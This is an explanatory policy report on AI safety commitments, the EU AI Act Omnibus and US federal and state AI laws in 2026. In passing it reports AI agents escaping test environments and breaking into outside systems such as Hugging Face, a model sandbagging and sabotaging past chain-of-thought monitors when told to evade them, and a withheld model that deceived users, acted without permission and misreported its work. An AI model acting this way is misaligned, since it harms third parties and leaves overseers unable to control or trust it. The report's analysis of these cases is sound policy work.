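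The first two commitments also depend on the definition of "highly capable". In February it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Since July it has meant either a model that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or a doubling of the rate of AI progress that plausibly comes from automated research. Anthropic explained that the second test isn't met if AI makes research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress stays level or slows for other reasons. A model that couldn't yet replace the staff could therefore transform the company's research without triggering either commitment.

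Anthropic's other revisions since February have strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April it added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover, which leaves the decision open. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an external review and to approve the reviewers. In May it rewrote its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons to cover catastrophes on the scale of COVID-19, where the old one required something far worse. But a model now meets the threshold only if it can substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists. In July the company stopped promising a full copy of each risk report to all staff with regular clearance, and instead promised one to at least 200 employees. It also promised to disclose when it has redacted the public version.

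### Was it a broken promise?

Critics accuse Anthropic of breaking its word, and on the pause they have a good case. A conditional promise is only worth something if it holds when the condition is met. Anthropic wrote that it chose to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels", so it withdrew the promise before the most demanding part could apply. It also can't say that the difficulty surprised it, because by its own account it recognised in 2023 that one company might be unable to provide the later safeguards alone. It hoped that governments would be helping by then.

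The usual defence of dropping a commitment is that a company should openly withdraw a promise it can't keep. Anthropic points out that it could have kept the old wording and defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that compliance was easy. That would have been worse, because outsiders would have kept relying on a rule that no longer constrained the company. Anthropic instead published both versions and its reasons, so anyone could see what it had removed.

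But the defence conflates two parts of the old promise, the safeguards and the pause. The safeguards may have been impossible, but a company can always stop training a model, even if doing so is expensive. To justify dropping the pause, Anthropic needs its other argument, that stopping alone could leave the world less safe. Whether it would depends on how rivals respond and how much Anthropic's safety research would lose. In Gan's model, which rests on strong assumptions, restraint by a single laboratory still makes a catastrophe less likely. Anthropic's argument is plausible, but the company hasn't shown that a pause would backfire, and the argument allows it to keep building and selling models.

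### OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in their exits earlier

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets High and Critical thresholds for several dangerous capabilities, with stronger safeguards at each. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

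Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended some measures for the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

All three policies make some protections depend on rivals' conduct, but they differ in how they handle uncertainty about that conduct. OpenAI's clause keeps the requirement in place until the company can show that a competitor has changed the situation. Anthropic's appendix requires a delay only if the company has strong evidence that its competitors are careful or far behind. Laboratories keep much of their work secret, so uncertainty is normal, and this makes OpenAI's wording the more demanding of the two. However, OpenAI still judges for itself whether the conditions hold, and it can rewrite the framework.

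### OpenAI slows down

Events in the summer of 2026 tested OpenAI's framework. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got out of their test environments and into real computer systems. In OpenAI's case, agents taking a hacking test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including part of the work on its next model, Astra. It used the time to isolate its training systems better and expand its monitoring. Smaller-scale work resumed under tighter controls, but OpenAI delayed some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

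A second concern emerged on 7 August, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would expand testing and pause any internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. This may have been the first public case of a frontier laboratory slowing a model because of cyber risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

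OpenAI had commercial reasons to hurry. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Constellation Research, 2026) noted that the company's releases had fallen behind its rivals' pace. OpenAI slowed down anyway, and its published framework gave it a reason to do so.

The delay was short. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company also judged its new safeguards sufficient. In tests designed to trick it into forbidden hacking work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

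OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it was better than Anthropic's most advanced models and released it only to businesses at first, so that they could fix their vulnerabilities.

OpenAI itself disclosed a weakness in the safeguards. One way to supervise such a model is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor this way than its predecessor. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI gave more weight to evidence that the model was less likely to break rules. That judgement is defensible, but OpenAI had a commercial interest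 in making it.

### The model that OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI had planned to follow with GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but it dropped the release on 28 September, a day before it signed the White House accord. In internal tests, the model had acted deceptively, taken actions without the user's permission and failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said that it fell short of OpenAI's bar in those areas, according to *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (Cross, 2026). *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) also cites a New York Times report that the model had missed the company's safety standards.

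OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint than a published policy, because the company gave up a nearly finished product. OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which cites a Wall Street Journal story.

But two things made the decision easier. OpenAI already had a strong product in GPT-6 Astra, which was less than four weeks old, and had released two companion models, Sol and Luna, the week before. Customers would also notice the faults, because a business that hands its email and accounts to an agent doesn't want one that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. OpenAI's caution about GPT-6.1 Astra therefore doesn't show how it would treat a model that endangered only people who weren't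 its customers.

Rivals kept releasing models in the meantime. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. In mid-November Alibaba, also Chinese, launched Qwen4-Max and said it rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

OpenAI didn't stop either. On 26 October it published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, 50 days after the company abandoned its predecessor. That predecessor had been planned for October, so users waited between 17 and 47 days longer for a new Astra. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) had described the September decision as a delay, which was accurate for the product line as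 a whole.

The new model was a clear commercial advance. According to OpenAI figures reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviewed OpenAI's safety report on the first model the company had released after finding that it met the High threshold for AI self-improvement, the capacity to speed up AI research. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as its developers intend. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading the monitoring of its reasoning. OpenAI responded with closer monitoring and further checks. Mowshowitz,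 a longtime critic of AI laboratories' safety work, credited the company for its candour but doubted that these measures would be enough when it mattered most.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of misreporting, yet the next Astra was less candid in one respect than GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. This doesn't prove that OpenAI lowered its standards, because the published comparison leaves out GPT-6.1 Astra, which may have been much worse than either. But after holding back for seven weeks, OpenAI had a model it considered good enough without having solved the underlying problem.

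### Moonshot gives up some hacking ability

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible gain and still released a model far more capable of hacking than its predecessor.

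Leaving dangerous material out of training makes particular sense for a company that publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as Moonshot did on 4 November. Anyone can then run the model without the developer's filters, and the developer can't recall it. The omission is one of the few protections that remain after release, although a determined user could train the model further on some of the missing material.

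Moonshot kept its standing despite the sacrifice. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on a general index of AI progress, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Moonshot's decision is a counterexample to the idea that Chinese developers will always take whatever capability they can get. But it is a single decision about one kind of misuse, and the benefit went mostly to potential victims of hacking, who aren't necessarily Moonshot's customers.

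### Why some promises held

How much each commitment would have set the company back explains much of this record. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which were manageable, and dropped a promise that might have stopped its development. Moonshot gave up a modest part of one of its model's skills, and OpenAI withheld a model when it had a new one to sell.

The length of a pause matters at least as much. OpenAI's pauses and delays lasted from two weeks to about seven, and the company could see how each might end, by securing its systems, finishing its tests or training a better-behaved model. Anthropic's old promise set no such limit. If the safeguards for a higher level were impossible, a pause could have lasted until governments or rivals acted. These cases suggest that companies will accept a short delay with a clear way to end it, but in none of them did a leading company stay behind for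 a year because its own rules required it.

Public attention probably helped OpenAI hold back. The Hugging Face incident had an outside victim and a known culprit, and another incident soon after would have been much more embarrassing. Anthropic dropped its pause with no comparable accident in the news. But a company also learns about its models from an incident, so it is hard to say whether OpenAI was responding to the publicity or the danger. If publicity was the main reason, OpenAI's caution should fade as people forget the incident.

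The public record may also make the industry look more careful than it is. Companies announce their pauses and publish their revised policies, but they have little reason to publicise a test they cut short or a safeguard they never built.

There is less evidence that fear of liability was decisive. In the model of Choi and colleagues, higher liability can end a race, and a company whose agents break into other people's systems has reason to worry about lawsuits. But Jain's stated reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra were about the model's conduct. The law can also discourage companies from making safety promises. California's SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to follow its published safety framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep difficult promises out of that document. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework and describes the RSP as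 voluntary.

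## What did pressure to compete change in the European Union's AI Act?

The European Union's AI Act binds any company that offers AI in the EU, and companies can't rewrite it as they can their own safety policies. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to start in stages over the next three years. In July 2026, the EU used a new law to postpone the longest set of duties, days before it was due to begin. The new law also trimmed some other rules and added a few new ones.

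### What the Act requires

The Act bans some uses of AI, such as manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities in harmful ways. Its transparency rules require that users know when they are dealing with a chatbot and that deepfakes carry a label.

Most of the Act's detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are standalone systems used for sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Others are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. Providers must manage the system's risks, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation and show that the system meets the requirements before they sell it.

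The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act identifies partly by a compute threshold, must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks. California's SB 53 covers much the same dangers. This chapter is therefore the part of the Act most directly relevant to catastrophic risks, although the Act exempts AI used only for military purposes.

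### A postponement with six days to spare

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the changes on 19 November 2025 in a bill called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under its plan, the high-risk rules would have started some months after the Commission judged the supporting technical standards ready, and no later than a set date for each kind of system. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, made those latest dates the fixed start dates.

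Negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April 2026 but disagreed about the list of product-safety laws tied to the Act, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, and the Council followed on 29 June. The new law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July, according to law firm A&O Shearman's guide *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems had been due to start six days later, on 2 August.

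| Duty | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling users about chatbots and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
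| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National "sandboxes", where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

For some systems, the delay will last much longer than the 16 or 12 months in the table. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts a high-risk system that reaches the market before its new date, until the provider significantly changes the design. A provider that puts just one unit on the market by then can keep selling the same model without meeting the requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The original Act had a similar exemption, but moving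 the date extends it to high-risk systems launched in the meantime. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay exempt indefinitely, whereas under the old date it would have had to comply from the start. Many developers update their software often enough to lose the exemption, though they now have a reason to avoid a major redesign.

### What the Omnibus cut and what it added

Four of the changes are permanent reductions:

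- Companies no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently. They must "take measures to support" that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. The stricter duty had applied since February 2025, so this cut weakened a rule already in force.
- AI that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.
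- Machinery moves out of the Act's direct requirements and into the EU's machinery law. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into that law, to apply by 2 August 2028.
- A provider that judges its system not to be high-risk, although it falls in a listed area, can register it with less information. The Commission had proposed abolishing this registration altogether, but Parliament and the Council kept it.

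The new bans followed a scandal over Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which people had used to make explicit deepfakes. The bans cover tools built to make such material, as well as general image generators that foreseeably produce it and lack adequate safeguards.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, also gained power. It alone now supervises most applications that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. For these it can inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover.

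### The duties on the most capable models

The Omnibus did not change the duties on general-purpose models. It amended one paragraph in the chapter on those models, about codes of practice, which set out ways for companies to comply. The Commission must now publish its view of whether a code is adequate, and can no longer approve one through a formal legal act. The articles that define systemic risk, require providers to reduce it and set the fines are unchanged since 2024.

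Those fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Since 2 August the AI Office has also been able to demand information, examine a model, order safeguards and have a model withdrawn. But the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) calls technical dialogue with companies "a first tool of choice" and promises more of it, reserving the formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough.

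The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

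The incidents were the Hugging Face hack and another escape from testing that summer, in which an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Euronews reported that the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission might open formal cases against both companies that month or in January. They would be the first cases under the Act's rules for general-purpose AI (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

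Any such case faces a legal difficulty because the Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. Lawyers have argued, either publicly or to Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, that the Act therefore does not cover the incidents.

If they are right, the Act's systemic-risk duties didn't cover what these agents did, however serious it was. That gap was already in the original Act, so competition in 2026 didn't create it.

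The AI Office is also small, with 140 staff in June 2026, 40 of whom worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In the four months after the AI Office gained its powers, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its successor, while the Commission was still deciding whether to open a case about the earlier incident.

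Companies have changed some practices anyway. Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the Act, and OpenAI is publishing summaries of its training data, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). Both are transparency measures, which cost much less than holding back a model.

### Why did the EU loosen these rules?

Parliament and the Council's main reason, given in the new law's preamble, was that the technical standards telling companies how to comply and the national authorities that would supervise those companies were both late. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing that 高 cites.

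Late technical standards explain the new dates well, but they don't explain the permanent cuts. Companies can train their staff without a technical standard, for example. The European Parliament and Council justified the cut to the training requirement by citing the burden on companies, particularly smaller ones. They wanted the registration cut to reduce costs and the machinery cut to avoid overlapping rules.

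The EU openly gave competitiveness as a motive for the whole Omnibus. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists it among ten packages of simpler rules that the Commission has proposed since February 2025, after EU leaders called for them. According to CoinGeek's *EU lawmakers agree provisional deal on simplified AI rules*, Cyprus, which chaired the Council during the final negotiations, said the deal would strengthen the EU's "digital sovereignty and overall competitiveness". The other packages cover areas including farming, chemicals, cars and food safety, so the EU was worried about the cost of regulation to its economy in general, which is a different pressure from a race to build the most powerful AI.

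In July 2025, more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, signed an open letter calling for a two-year pause covering both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Commission ruled out a pause that month, then in November proposed one for high-risk systems only. Lobbying may explain this reversal, but so may further delays to the standards. The decision to move machinery out of the Act is similarly hard to attribute. Manufacturers and the governments of countries where they employ many people had an obvious interest in it, but overlap between two sets of safety rules is a real burden.

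American pressure does not explain the pattern of changes well. The duties on general-purpose models fall mainly on American companies, so a concession to Washington should have started with those duties, but the EU left them alone. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Trump threatened tariffs after the EU fined Google under a different law in July 2026. Parliament and the Council had already voted by then. His threat may matter more for enforcement, since a large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would give him another grievance.

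The survival of the frontier rules is therefore weaker evidence of durability than it first appears. Europe has few frontier developers, so strict duties on the most advanced models cost European industry relatively little. The EU postponed the high-risk rules, which apply to its manufacturers, banks and employers. The frontier rules would be better tested if a European company were close to the lead in AI and blamed the Act for holding it back.

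Civil society groups saw the changes as disguised deregulation. In November 2025, more than 120 organisations and trade unions warned that the Commission's wider digital plans, which also covered privacy law, would be a historic rollback of people's rights. Their objection is strongest against the permanent cuts, because those will remain after any shortage of standards ends. It is weaker against the treatment of frontier models, where the groups are now more concerned about enforcement. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society was urging EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act.

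### Is a delay erosion or repair?

Delaying a rule erodes regulation while the delay lasts, because companies don't have to follow the rule. A delay can also improve regulation if the rule works better than it would have if it had started on time. If the high-risk rules had begun in August 2026, companies would have had to guess how to comply, and authorities in many countries weren't ready to check. A rule that starts under those conditions can erode anyway because it isn't enforced.

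What happens in December 2027 will help to show whether the EU postponed the rules to repair the law or used late standards as a pretext. If the standards and authorities are in place and the rules start on time, the case for repair will be good. If everything is ready and the EU postpones the rules again, late standards will look like a pretext. Another delay because preparations had slipped again would be the hardest result to interpret, since national governments both appoint the authorities and vote in the Council, so a government that dislikes the rules can help to create the reason for postponing them.

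The Commission has until August 2028 to put equivalent protections into the machinery law. If the new requirements match the AI Act's, the change will have moved the duties to another law without weakening them.

The exemption for systems already on the market is harder to defend as a fix to the law. If a hiring system from 2026 stays unchanged, better standards in 2027 won't help an applicant it rejects in 2031.

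## Which AI safety rules have survived in the United States?

The European Union could keep its rules for the most advanced models unchanged with little harm to European industry, but similar rules in the United States would apply mostly to American companies. Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models. The country relies instead on presidential orders, laws in three states, and the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

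### Presidential orders

President Biden signed the executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* on 30 October 2023. Most of it instructed federal agencies, but one part required companies developing the most powerful models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. This part did not give the government power to stop a release. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence.

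Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after it was issued. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have required the companies to report quarterly, but never finalized it. A final regulation would have been harder to remove, because an agency usually has to publish a proposal to repeal one and consider public comments.

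Three days after the revocation, Trump ordered officials to find and undo anything done under Biden's order that stood in the way of American leadership in AI. His AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) lists export controls, protection of intellectual property and national security screening among the plan's main tools for keeping American AI from foreign adversaries. But part of Biden's approach survived. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute continued as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the plan tasked it with evaluating frontier models for national security risks.

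On 2 June 2026, Trump brought back a federal review of new AI models, 17 months after abolishing the old one (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the review covers, using a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. Companies can decline to take part, and the order explicitly does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit.

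Even a voluntary review met resistance inside the administration. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, delayed the order, but Trump later signed practically the same document, according to an assessment in BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Opponents feared that a voluntary system would become mandatory.

In a June essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing of AI models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He argued that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would lock in its own dominance.

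The restored review was weaker than the one Trump had abolished, since Biden's reports were compulsory and covered more kinds of danger. But Trump restored it even though he opposed AI regulation and Congress had not forced him to. The order also required agencies to strengthen their own computer systems within weeks, which suggests he acted because AI's hacking ability had become a problem for the government itself. Competition with China was no reason to ignore that problem.

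### What three states enacted

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024, would have required more of AI developers than any state law since. Developers would have had to build in a way to shut their models down completely, hire outside auditors every year, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security. He also worried that it would curtail innovation. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, so competition may have contributed to the veto, but a governor could raise Newsom's first objection even without competition.

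Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53. The law firm Kilpatrick (2025) noted that the law focuses on transparency and omits the audits and "kill switches" that made the 2024 proposals controversial. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents, and send California summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They may not punish employees who report safety concerns. An earlier draft would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

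New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was weakened more before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended act drops the ban, cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and closely resembles SB 53.

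Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, follows the same model but restores one of the duties that California had dropped by making large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The law also has stronger channels for employees to report problems internally and stops Illinois cities from making their own AI rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

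| Law | Status | Yearly outside audits | Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Yes | Yes | A share of the model's training cost |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Starts January 2027 | No | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
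| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 2027 | Yes, from January 2028 | No | $1 million, then $3 million |

Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), a reporter for Capitol News Illinois. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result "essentially a national framework". A company that writes a safety framework for California has done most of the work needed to comply with the other two states' laws.

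No court has struck down any of these laws, but only California's has had time to be tested. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework called for. OpenAI disputed this. The state's attorney general can seek fines, but outsiders have trouble judging whether a company has broken the law, because companies send their incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services and the law exempts those reports from public-records requests. The office must start publishing anonymised summaries in 2027.

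States postpone their AI laws too. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) records that Newsom signed a bill in October 2025 delaying the California AI Transparency Act, which was due to start in January 2026. The delay affected a law that is mainly about identifying AI-generated content, while SB 53 started on time.

### Attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, as part of a large budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. There was no frontier safety law for the senators to defend, because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 nine months earlier and SB 53 was still a bill. But the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws on deepfakes, children's safety and the copying of musicians' voices, which had many Republican supporters. Frontier laws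 benefited from its removal, although the fight was mostly about other issues.

Supporters tried that autumn to attach preemption to the annual defence bill and failed again. On 11 December Trump issued an executive order that created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones, and threatened some states' broadband funding. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the plan depended on persuading judges or frightening legislators. The order criticised only one law by name, Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order, and the Illinois Senate passed SB 315 the following May by 52 votes to 5, as *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements* (2026) reports.

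The order also asked for a plan that Congress could enact. The White House (2026) produced a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which has not become law.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill that would preempt for three years state laws on the development of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. In return for the states' supporters, large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. Trahan's office wrote that the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. However, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the bill itself does not distinguish between federalising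 a law and preempting it.

Much of the draft is familiar, including its revenue cutoff and definition of catastrophic risk, which closely match SB 53's. The daily fines could make it stricter for companies than the laws it would replace, but states would lose the chance to go further while the override lasted. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the bill turned a floor into a ceiling. His objection is strongest if AI changes a great deal in those three years, because states could not respond with new rules on its development.

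A draft Senate bill would go further both in regulating developers and in limiting state laws. Majority Leader John Thune is negotiating it with Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a September Reuters account of its terms. The bill would require developers to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and companies could challenge a block in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

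The negotiators had not published a text or decided who would run the safety tests. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared the talks would let the industry police itself.

If Congress passed the bill with the power to block releases intact, preemption would strengthen the rules on catastrophic risk, because no state can now stop a release. It would also leave those rules entirely to the federal government. A future administration that disliked the law could decline to block any release, and the states would no longer have their own rules. Letting state attorneys general enforce a federal standard, as Obernolte and Trahan propose, would reduce that danger.

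### 29 September 2026

Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said in September that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium on AI development would make America lose its edge over China. On 29 September, after a summer in which several companies' AI agents had broken into outside systems, Trump hosted Johnson and the heads of the leading AI companies for lunch at the White House. Asked afterward why the public should trust the executives to regulate themselves, Trump said they were "outstanding people."

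That day he and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of oversight:

- Companies monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
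- An internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord contains no penalty and leaves open whether some of its terms should later become law. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

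Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a much stricter bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual debate and vote but that any one senator can block. His bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would have had to write safety plans, give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release, and report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

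Cruz objected, telling the Senate that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power. He said he would prefer a role for independent judges and that federal standards also had to address the "patchwork" of state laws. He described AI as a race with China and warned against legislating in haste. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) notes that the bill didn't yet have a number. One senator's objection to a bill that no committee had considered is weak evidence of how the whole Senate would vote, but it does show how easily a federal rule can be stopped.

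Republicans also disagree with one another. Senator Rand Paul blocked a bill from Senator John Kennedy, a fellow Republican. On the day of the lunch, Republican Senator Josh Hawley called in the Washington Post for mandatory testing of models before release. Touchberry (2026) wrote in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* that lawmakers are "all over the map" on AI even within their parties.

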